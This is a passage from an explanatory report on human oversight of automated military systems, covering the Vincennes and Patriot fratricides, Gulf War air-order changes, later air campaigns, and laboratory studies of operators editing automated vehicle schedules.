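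The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information, which is the closest thing to a machine-alone baseline. The reviewing officers disagreed about this. General Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. He added that an unidentified "assumed hostile" would have been treated the same as an F-14.

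The crew of the Sides provides a rough comparison. Two of its operators watched the same aircraft and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. But the airliner was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not in the gunfight, so its captain could safely wait, which Rogers thought he himself could not do.

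Crowe and the investigators agreed it was a practical fault that the officers making the decision could not see altitude on the screens they were watching. They recommended that the Navy consider displaying it there, and Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending". The investigators also wanted the transponder query to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Either change might have interrupted the sequence of errors without giving the computer more authority to fire.

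The investigation also called for research into how stress affects the crews of such ships. The Navy then ran the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which developed experimental displays and team training for combat information centres. One prototype display showed the evidence for and against a hostile identification and plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that an officer could quickly see whether it was climbing or descending. If Dotterway is right, training crews to handle stress would not have addressed the main problem. A calm operator who typed 4474 would also have seen the wrong aircraft, and the remedy would have been to stop ships from reusing a number so soon.

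### Patriot's eleven engagements

Patriot is a ground-based system of radar, control station and launchers that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's task there was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot would therefore fire at a friendly aircraft only if a person or a machine had mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

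Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. Three airmen died, and the fratricide rate was 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

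Press counts of 3 in 12, or 25 per cent, probably add to the 11 another incident on the board's list, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Although this was friendly fire, it does not belong in a measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because the Patriot battery was the one fired on.

### Automatic mode and the seconds available

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and led the laboratory's assessment of the 2003 shootings. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

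Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in a lower and much busier part of the sky, where an aircraft is easier to confuse with a missile. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its practice after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the results looked good. By 2003, automatic fire supervised by an operator was the normal way to engage ballistic missiles, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

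The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide. Patriot units taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, and the Army's inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the training courses never covered this. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in key positions after 1991.

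The crews followed a wrong classification, which Hawley calls automation bias. The term describes what happened, but it can mislead readers about the cause. The Army had evidence that Patriot's record was worse than crews believed, but did not tell them. Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. Some days later, a battalion's radar picture showed a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries below him were still in automatic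 mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

The officer removed a safeguard without realising that it was the only thing preventing a launch, so he neither accepted the system's recommendation nor overrode it. A decision log would record an engagement to which nobody objected, and an analyst could easily count it as human approval. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and doubted that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft.

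Hawley, an insider, had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account partly describes his own prediction coming true. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training, but gave more weight than he did to two failures outside the Patriot control station. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and links with other radars were so weak that a battery could be largely isolated. As a result, an operator who doubted the screen would have had few ways to check it.

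### How a tiny error rate produced an 18 per cent fratricide rate

During the 30 days the board examined, allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, q the chance that Patriot fires at any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles it engages. The share of engagements that hit friends is then:

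share = N × q / (N × q + M)

Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties make q about 1 in 20,500, so Patriot did not engage 99.995 per cent of friendly flights. The table shows what other error rates would have produced in the same war, assuming every sortie carried the same risk.

| Chance of firing at a friendly sortie | Expected wrongful engagements | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
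| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

The task was harder than this suggests, because several of the about 60 Patriot units in the field might track the same aircraft. The board put the number of possible sightings, each a chance to make a mistake, in the millions.

The 18 per cent also depends on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had faced 900 missiles with the same 41,000 friendly sorties and the same error rate, it would still have shot down two friendly aircraft, but they would have made up only 0.2 per cent of its engagements. The same software would then look much safer by that measure.

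On these figures, telling operators to intervene more would not have been enough. If they had cancelled all 11 engagements, they would have saved two aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through, an override precision of 18 per cent. By the break-even rule for cancelled strikes, that would have reduced total harm only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Few commanders would have accepted that trade in 2003, when they feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical weapons. If operators had instead stopped both wrongful engagements and mistakenly cancelled one correct one, precision would have been 67 per cent. The value of overriding therefore depended almost entirely on whether operators could tell friendly aircraft from missiles in the time they had.

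The board's public summary does not cover whether Patriot crews stopped any other engagements in 2003, and its full report is classified. The 18 per cent is therefore an error rate for engagements that went ahead and does not measure how often crews overrode the system.

### Operator control against missile speed

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It reasoned that designers had built a largely automatic system to counter heavy missile attacks, whereas the 2003 war involved a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Hawley's team also wanted people to make the final decision to fire.

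However, a heavy attack may leave too little time for people to check every target. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to check each one, the crew can check only six. A system that waits for approval lets the other six through, while one that fires unless stopped fires at all 12, including the six that nobody has checked. Hawley accepts that large salvos clearly require a high level of automation, and says that operators who trust the system too little can be as harmful as those who trust it too much.

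The war included a brief period of strict human control over Patriot. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas it was defending, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

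Operators also struggle to supervise a system that is almost always right, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and someone who has been watching passively needs time to understand what is going on. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

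People can exercise some control before an emergency. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, routes on which Patriot units would expect friendly aircraft. Because these are set in advance, they protect pilots without using any of the operator's 10 seconds. But a corridor protects aircraft only if crews know where it is and treat an aircraft's presence there as strong evidence that it is not hostile. Flight 655 was inside its assigned air corridor when the Vincennes's missiles hit it, and Admiral Crowe argued that this proved little, since an attacker might choose a corridor as cover.

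### What later tests and retraining showed

The Army changed both the system and the way crews used it. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one addition, a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Commanders had improvised the same safeguard by putting launchers on standby, but Weapon Safe avoids the problem that the officer ran into in the F/A-18 case.

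A larger software upgrade, PDB-6, was meant to fix many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army also planned to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a new coordination centre with a better view of the air battle. A unit trained for the operational test in 2005 and 2006. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or mismatched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, but he gives no rate to compare with the 18 per cent in Iraq. The unit had also fallen short of its training goals, so the test could not cleanly separate faults in the new software from its users' inexperience.

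Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6, an upgrade intended partly to improve human control, demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. By their account, it had made the system harder to control. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester reached a similar conclusion after a later Patriot test.

Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School on training that used deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases, instead of routine drills. Experienced soldiers coached crews from an operational unit on stand-alone simulators. The team reported positive results for both performance and acceptance, though its account in Armed Forces Journal includes no scores. Units could later buy the simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

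By 2017 crews were learning how to question Patriot's classifications, and their training included situations like those of 2003. Hawley still thought the courses were too short, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Errors like those in Iraq kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews that do well on rehearsed cases may have learned to recognise the exercise, and the test results suggest that retraining helped crews more with errors they had already seen than with new ones.

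### The shootdowns over Kuwait in 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur și* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived.

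Many people first suspected a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) drew the comparison with 2003, but acknowledged that the cause might be software, human error or both. Two days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired at all three F-15s. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* noted that Reuters could not independently confirm this. If this account is true, the error was not a repeat of Patriot's automatic fire, though a radar operator or a computer could still have misled the pilot by misidentifying the aircraft.

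Central Command's statement does not mention automation, and no public official finding has identified it as a cause. In December 2026 the Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* still attributed the losses simply to Kuwaiti air defences. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, investigators were asking in March whether the fighters' identification signals worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two forces could talk to each other. The Defense Science Board had found serious faults in identification and communication after the Patriot shootings 23 years earlier.

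## Changes to targets and timing in air campaigns, 1991 to 2003

The 1991 air war against Iraq is a rare case with a public count of how often commanders changed a plan after issuing it. The count shows how late changes affect the crews who carry them out. Because people wrote the plan and computers mostly stored and sent it, the count can't be used to judge how well people correct an AI.

### How planners built the 1991 order

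The U.S. Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey six months after the war, and civilians led most of its research teams. The survey's *Planning and Command and Control* (1993) follows the air tasking order from pencil draft to bombing. Each order covered more than 2,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and took three days to prepare and carry out.

On the first day, a planning group under Brigadier General Buster Glosson turned the commanders' guidance into a master attack plan. The plan began as handwritten sheets listing targets, times and aircraft, which staff typed into a personal computer. A night shift chose weapons and aimpoints, and grouped the bombers with the fighters and radar jammers that would protect them. It then filled in a worksheet for each bombing mission.

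The worksheets went to a separate office by 4.30 the next morning, where staff added tanker aircraft and airspace routes and typed everything into the Computer Assisted Force Management System. The system was supposed to send the order to the air bases at 6 p.m. Flying began at 5 a.m. on the third day, so a unit had at least 11 hours to plan its missions if everything ran on time.

The finished order sometimes ran to about 1,000 pages. Aircraft carriers could not receive it reliably by computer. The Navy tried at least five methods and found that flying it out to the ships was the fastest. The command centre had no interactive planning software. Weapons specialists used standard formulas to estimate how many bombs a target needed, but no program recommended which target to strike or when.

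A bomber might depend on a tanker from one base, jammers from another and fighters from a third. If a planner moved the bomber's attack by an hour, the schedules of all these supporting aircraft had to change too, and planners might already have assigned the tanker's fuel to other aircraft.

### How many sorties changed

Planners scheduled 116,818 sorties over the 43 days of the war. The command centre's log records 22,942 sorties changed after the order went out. The survey sorted these changed sorties into categories.

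| What changed | Sorties | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target, for reasons other than weather | 5,865 | 26% |
| Call sign, tanker, mission number or unspecified detail | 4,953 | 22% |
| New sortie added | 4,261 | 19% |
| Time over target or refuelling time | 3,550 | 15% |
| Cancelled, no reason given | 2,066 | 9% |
| Any change or cancellation because of weather | 1,252 | 5% |
| Diverted or added to hunt Scud missiles | 553 | 2% |
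| Cancelled for lack of a tanker, an aircraft or a rested crew | 406 | 2% |
| Cancelled for maintenance | 36 | under 1% |

The changes equalled almost 20 per cent of planned sorties, but 4,261 of the changes were extra flights that had never been in the order. Without them the figure is about 16 per cent. That figure includes both new call signs, which hardly affect a pilot, and new targets, which may require different bombs, maps and escorts. Target changes alone came to about 5 per cent of planned sorties.

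The log is also incomplete. Officers made many changes by telephone and did not write all of them down. Where an entry left out the number of aircraft, the researchers estimated it. They advised readers to trust their figures only to about the nearest ten.

There were no changes on the first day and 68 on the second, because planners had spent five months preparing those two orders. The log lists 975 changes for the fifth day, when 2,286 sorties were planned. From then on there were usually around 500 changes a day.

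Part of this jump was deliberate. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, had refused to let the planners write a complete order for the third day in advance because he thought they would become too attached to their script to react to the Iraqis. The office that had to turn that day's plan into an order had never seen the planners' worksheets before. At 10 p.m., four hours after the deadline, it had finished only 30 or 40 per cent of the order, and Major General John Corder, the director of operations, sent the order out incomplete.

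Refueling caused much of the early trouble with late changes. Planners had assigned each tanker to particular bombers, so a single late change could leave several aircraft without fuel. They solved this by stationing tankers in set areas and planning 20 to 40 fewer tanker flights a day, which left spare tankers for emergencies and late changes.

### Why planners changed the order

Glosson said after the war that weather caused more changes than anything else, but it is the recorded cause of only 5 per cent of the changes in the log, and nearly a third of those fell on the fifth day. Both accounts may be partly right. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) calls the weather one of the longest bad spells in the region's recent history. After the first week, though, planners used forecasts to avoid cloudy areas before they issued the order, and a target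 dropped at that stage would not appear in the log.

The survey does not count how many changes came from new intelligence or from commanders' changing priorities. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, Glosson's chief planner for Iraq, said there was a reason for every changed target but no time to record every reason. The largest category in the log, 5,865 target changes, therefore has no recorded explanation.

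In one known case, in mid-February, Horner ordered heavy bombing of an Iraqi division that had mistreated coalition prisoners. In another, early in the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the overall commander, happened to see a radar image of an Iraqi convoy and telephoned Horner to demand an attack. The image was several hours old by the time it reached Horner's headquarters. The radar aircraft that had spotted the convoy had already directed an attack on it, so Schwarzkopf's order added work without affecting the outcome.

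The hunt for Scuds, the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia, put the most pressure on planners to react quickly. They scheduled about 4,750 sorties against Scuds, and late changes affected only about 12 per cent as many. Iraqi crews could set up, fire and leave within an hour, and they mostly worked at night. Reacting quickly was not always enough to find a launcher. On 11 February, F-15E bomber crews received a launcher's coordinates within five minutes of a launch but could not find it. Two nights earlier, the crews of two F-15Es had seen a missile take off and could not find the launcher.

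The pilots needed more exact positions and a way to tell launchers from decoys. The delay formula for escaping targets assumes that an aircraft will find its target if it arrives in time, but this was often untrue over western Iraq.

### What happened to the changed missions

The survey does not report how many changed missions hit their new targets or what the original missions would have achieved, but it describes a few attacks in detail.

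On 21 January, 24 F-16s had orders to bomb targets around Baghdad. Planners later reassigned them to two airfields in western Iraq, but that change never appeared in the order. All 24 aircraft instead attacked the targets listed in the change log, a suspected chemical weapons plant and an airfield about 30 miles west of the original targets. The planners' records showed that F-16s had hit the chemical plant but omitted the 16 aircraft that had bombed the airfield.

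Eight F-111 bombers fared worse on the same day. Their target changed from the Tallil area in southern Iraq to H-2, an airfield in the west, and no record explains why. Only two dropped their bombs. Four turned back because they had no tanker, and two had computer or navigation faults. The order also assigned the F-111s the same jamming and anti-radar aircraft as the F-16s, although the planned attacks were 11 hours and some 200 miles apart. The late change may have left the four aircraft without a tanker, but it did not cause the computer faults, and the confusion over escorts began in the worksheets.

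The survey picked another case at random from thousands, which makes it better evidence of how often plans and orders diverged. On 2 February, 16 F-111s were due to attack H-3, another western airfield. The final plan, which Glosson signed, sent all of them against chemical weapons bunkers. The order that reached their base sent four against the bunkers and the other 12 against aircraft shelters first. Apparently nobody told the office that compiled the order about the difference. Two aircraft hit bunkers and five more reported hitting something, but the records do not show whether those five followed the order or the plan.

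Commanders could not easily check results from the air. Each day, coalition aircraft flew about 75 reconnaissance sorties, while American aircraft alone flew about 1,600 strike sorties. Planners often chose a day's targets without knowing whether the previous day's strikes had destroyed theirs. Some late changes diverted aircraft from targets that might still have been intact, and some missions that went ahead as planned bombed targets that had already been destroyed.

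### The argument over late changes

Aircrews complained most about late changes. F-15E crews wanted at least six hours' notice before take-off, because they sometimes had too little time to plan the attack and load the right bombs. F-117 stealth bomber crews reported that more than about four changes to a night's missions became dangerous, because they had to rush the work of avoiding air defences and each other. F-111 crews objected to Glosson's planners telephoning them directly with new targets. The command centre did not know about these calls, so it could not arrange tankers or escorts.

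Glosson saw war as managing chaos and thought that predictable plans got people killed. He also feared at first that politicians would stop the campaign within days, so a postponed target might never be bombed. Colonel Anthony Tolin, another senior planner, admitted that late changes were hard on the crews, but thought it worse to send them against targets that somebody else had just destroyed. Horner knew about the telephone calls and did not believe they harmed the campaign.

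One planner thought his own office should have left the next day's missions alone and put any missed target into a later order. The survey could not establish whether that would have wasted fewer sorties. The choice depends on how long a target stays in place. Crews could have waited two days to attack an airfield and used the time to plan properly, but a convoy would have moved by then.

Army commanders complained that they nominated Iraqi ground units for bombing before the land invasion, only to find that the aircraft had gone elsewhere. According to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's history *The Generals' War* (1995), the dispute reached Lieutenant General Calvin Waller, Schwarzkopf's deputy, who took charge of ranking the army's nominations. Waller clashed angrily with Glosson over aircraft diverted without his knowledge.

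The airmen replied that Iraqi units moved, so a position the army had nominated could be out of date before a bomber arrived. Schwarzkopf also changed the plan himself at a meeting every evening at seven. Waller objected partly on grounds of authority, since the airmen could at least have told him about a diversion even if it was justified. Nobody kept a log of the reasons for changes, which might have shown how often the army's information was out of date and how often the planners simply preferred other targets.

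### Assigned areas instead of assigned targets

Over Kuwait and southern Iraq, air commanders reduced the need for late changes by dividing the battlefield into squares called kill boxes, roughly 30 miles on each side. The order assigned a pilot a box and a time, and the pilot searched the box for tanks, guns and trucks. From early February, experienced F-16 pilots known as killer scouts patrolled the same boxes day after day and pointed out targets to arriving aircraft.

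The boundaries of a kill box are set in advance and keep pilots away from friendly troops and from each other without anyone approving each target. A pilot who skips a burned-out tank and attacks an intact one has changed the target but still followed the order, so the command centre's log does not record the change.

The drawback was that pilots had to choose targets from several miles up, where they could not always tell whether a vehicle was a tank, a decoy or a wreck from the previous day.

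### Flying higher to save aircraft

Another rule made height a problem. In the first nights of the war, gunfire and short-range missiles brought down several coalition aircraft that attacked at very low level. Commanders soon moved most attacks to medium altitude, out of reach of most Iraqi guns, and the rule applied regardless of the target.

More than nine in ten bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided, which are less accurate when dropped from higher altitudes. The U.S. General Accounting Office's *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* (1997) concluded that attacking from higher altitudes protected aircraft but made unguided bombs less effective.

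Simple geometry explains much of the loss. Suppose a pilot's typical aiming error is 5 feet for every 1,000 feet between the aircraft and the target. At 5,000 feet, half the bombs land within 25 feet of the aimpoint. At 20,000 feet, half land within 100 feet. If the misses spread evenly around the aimpoint in a bell curve, the chance of landing within a distance R is:

chance of a hit = 1 − 0.5^((R / C)²)

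C is the radius of the circle that contains half the bombs. In an invented example, a bomb must land within 25 feet of a dug-in tank to destroy it. The chance of that is 50 per cent from 5,000 feet and about 4 per cent from 20,000 feet, so a pilot would need two bombs from the lower height to expect one hit, and about 24 from the higher. The example leaves out wind, which makes high drops even less accurate.

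Laser-guided bombs lost far less accuracy when dropped from higher up because they steer themselves as they fall, although cloud could hide the target from the laser. The same rule therefore reduced the accuracy of an F-16 with ordinary bombs much more than that of an F-117 with guided ones. Flying higher saved aircraft and crews, but it meant more bombs, more flights and more misses for each tank destroyed. The misses mostly hit sand in empty desert, but they would have hit houses in a town.

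### Vetoes over Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. The leading governments among the alliance's 19 members reviewed sensitive targets, especially in Belgrade, before aircraft could attack them. Benjamin Lambeth's RAND study *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) describes the frustration of Lieutenant General Michael Short, the air commander, who wanted to hit the Yugoslav leadership hard from the first night. Approvals arrived piecemeal, so his staff had trouble planning more than a few days ahead.

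France refused to approve some targets, and President Jacques Chirac said afterwards that bridges were still standing in Belgrade because of French objections. Short's supporters argue that such vetoes prolonged both the war and the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians. The governments replied that killing large numbers of people in Belgrade might have split the alliance, which would have ended the campaign. Neither side can test its claim. *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (Human Rights Watch, 2000) estimates that the bombing killed about 500 civilians, but there is no such estimate of how many people the vetoes spared.

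On 7 May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, even though the target had passed through several layers of approval. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred yards away but had worked out its location wrongly. Reviewers checked the coordinates against databases that still showed the embassy at its old address, and because they shared the same faulty information, each extra check added little. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that one intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised his concerns before the strike. The officer had no direct way to cancel the attack, and it went ahead.

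In Kosovo, NATO at first kept its aircraft above about 15,000 feet, and it lost no pilots in combat during the war. On 14 April its pilots mistook a convoy of refugees near Djakovica for military vehicles and killed about 70 people. Commanders then accepted more danger to aircrews and let some pilots fly lower to identify vehicles before attacking.

### Waiting for clearance in Afghanistan

By the time the United States attacked the Taliban in October 2001, crews were used to choosing targets late. The U.S. Navy reported that about 80 per cent of strike aircraft left their carriers without an assigned target and received one in the air. This was quick for most targets because a soldier on the ground could describe what he saw.

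Strikes on senior leaders took longer. Officers at the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia had to ask Central Command in Florida, where lawyers and senior commanders reviewed the request. Thomas Ricks reported in The Washington Post in November 2001 that Air Force officers believed they had top Taliban or al-Qaeda figures in their sights as many as ten times in six weeks but did not get clearance in time.

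The figure of ten is based on what frustrated officers believed, and it may be too high. A convoy that looked important from the air might have carried a minor commander or a family. In February 2002, a missile from a CIA drone killed three men at Zhawar Kili. The operators had thought one of them was a tall al-Qaeda leader, but local people said the men had been collecting scrap metal.

### Fast strikes in Iraq

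In 2003 the U.S. Air Force prepared for quick attacks by keeping armed aircraft overhead and having a dedicated team in the air headquarters check and assign urgent targets. Its summary of the invasion, *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers* (2003), lists 156 strikes on time-sensitive targets such as leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 on other targets that appeared too late for the air tasking order.

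The best-known strike on an Iraqi leader in 2003 took place on 7 April, after an informant reported that Saddam Hussein was in a building in the Mansour district of Baghdad. A B-1 bomber crew dropped four 2,000-pound bombs about 12 minutes after receiving the coordinates. Saddam was not among the dead. In *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch (2003) counted 18 civilians killed there and found that none of the 50 acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed its intended target. Many of those strikes relied on intercepted satellite phone calls, which could place a phone only within about 100 metres, and faster approval would not have reduced that error.

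Commanders kept a slower approval process for the riskiest strikes. Any attack that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said after the invasion of Iraq that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

Rumsfeld rejected none of the strikes submitted to him, but planners may already have dropped the worst proposals or chosen smaller bombs to bring estimated civilian deaths below 30. Moseley did not say how many strikes they altered to stay under the limit.

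## Laboratory tests of operators who could edit an automated plan, 2000 to 2020

Nobody could rerun the air war over Iraq to see what the original orders would have achieved, but researchers can run the same kind of mission in a simulator with and without a person changing the computer's plan. The Navy's TADMUS programme had tested displays and team training. In the 2000s, engineers and psychologists began to measure how people's changes affected a plan's results, and these were among the first direct measurements of intervention. The planning software followed rules and formulas its designers wrote, and did not learn from examples as today's AI does.

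Many of the experiments come from one group, the Humans and Automation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Mary Cummings directed.

### One operator and four vehicles

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) tested whether a person could improve on an automatic planner. Each participant supervised a simulated helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find moving targets, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

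The vehicles divided the work by bidding. Each calculated how much a task would add to the value of its own plan and bid that amount. Suppose that inspecting a harbour would add 40 points to the boat's plan but only 25 to the helicopter's, because the helicopter would have to fly back for fuel. After they exchange bids, the boat takes the harbour and the helicopter bids for another task. The vehicles repeated this until no two held the same task. They needed to share only their bids, so the planner could assign ten tasks to four vehicles in under a second.

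A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets. The software divided the map into cells and gave each one a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle looked at a cell, the software updated the probability:

new probability = old probability × (1 − share of the cell observed)

A cell with a 20 per cent chance of hiding a target would drop to 10 per cent after a vehicle had seen half of it. The figure could rise again, because a target might drive in from a neighbouring cell.

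The planner looked only four waypoints ahead, so a vehicle could keep searching nearby cells while a large area further off went unsearched. It was limited to four because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. If a vehicle could turn in eight directions at each waypoint, there would be 4,096 possible paths of four steps, but almost 17 million of eight steps.

The operator assigned tasks through the planner and could not steer the vehicles directly. The operator could click on a neglected part of the map to create a search task, which the vehicles had to fit into their schedule. When the planner proposed a new schedule, the operator could accept it, keep the current one, or drag extra tasks into the proposal to see whether the vehicles could do them. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for a task, it dropped out of the proposal. The operator also had to identify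 each target and approve every weapon launch.

Changing a proposed schedule is an override, but creating a search task is not, because it gives the planner new work without altering its existing recommendations. Both actions affected the results, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

### The obedient operator

The researchers estimated what the planner would achieve alone by having one person play a perfectly obedient operator in 27 trials. This person opened every new schedule when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never added a search task. The trials only approximated a machine-alone baseline because the system could not attack anything without a person's approval.

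The researchers compared these trials with the sessions of nine participants, who on average changed about 30 per cent of the schedules they saw.

| Measure | Nine participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with frequent prompts, no clear difference with prompts every two minutes |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more |
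| Keeping track of known targets | No detectable improvement on the planner, which managed 79% to 99% of the time |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The participants helped with searching, where they could see neglected areas beyond the planner's four waypoints, but not with tracking, which required quickly calculating where several targets would be and which vehicle could get back to each in time.

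Finding more targets did not lead to more hostile targets being destroyed. Cummings and colleagues say that attacks followed fixed rules, so the software could position the armed drone without help, but this does not explain why finding extra targets made no difference. The single armed drone may have had no time for more attacks, or few of the extra targets may have been hostile. A commander who counted only destroyed targets would have seen no benefit from the operators' changes.

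The 50 per cent figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants. The researchers excluded the 22 who had not consistently reviewed schedules when prompted, and justified this partly by pointing out that the nine had performed better. The result therefore shows what cooperative operators achieved, not what an average operator would add. If the nine found 50 per cent more targets than the baseline and the other 22 found 10 per cent fewer (an invented figure), the average gain across all 31 would be only about 7 per cent.

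Override precision also cannot be calculated from the experiment, because an edited schedule is not simply right or wrong. The researchers could measure only the outcome of the whole mission, and they did not randomly assign some people to edit schedules and others to accept them.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Each participant flew three ten-minute missions, with prompts to review a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could produce a slightly better schedule about every ten seconds, but the researchers withheld new schedules until the next prompt.

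Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had already used the experiment to study the effect of these prompts. They concluded that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Even the nine cooperative participants searched less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every two minutes.

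Part of the reason was that reviewing schedules took attention. A ten-minute mission has about 20 prompts if they come every 30 seconds and five if they come every two minutes. If each review took ten seconds, the operator would spend a third of the mission comparing schedules with 30-second prompts and a twelfth with two-minute prompts. The experiment used a single screen, so the operator couldn't see the map while looking at schedules.

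The other part of the increase in area searched came from delays to other work. When prompts were further apart, new tracking and attack tasks waited longer for the next approved schedule, which left the vehicles free to search in the meantime. Human attention does not explain this part, because the vehicles searched more ground even with the obedient operator, who spent almost no time on reviews.

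Most participants either largely ignored the prompts or replanned when they chose. Those who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own raised their workload and limited the vehicles' performance. The nine who reviewed schedules on time did well, even though they disagreed with the contents of almost a third of the schedules and changed them.

This does not prove that following prompts made people perform better. The nine played more video games than average, which may have helped them with the whole task. Poor performers also tended to have a low opinion of unmanned aircraft in general.

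### Letting operators set the pace

Because so many people ignored the fixed prompts, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, let 29 people set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

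People used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and their choices depended heavily on where it started. The median interval over the whole mission was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and 93 seconds when it started at 120. The researchers suspect that people in the 120-second missions got bored waiting.

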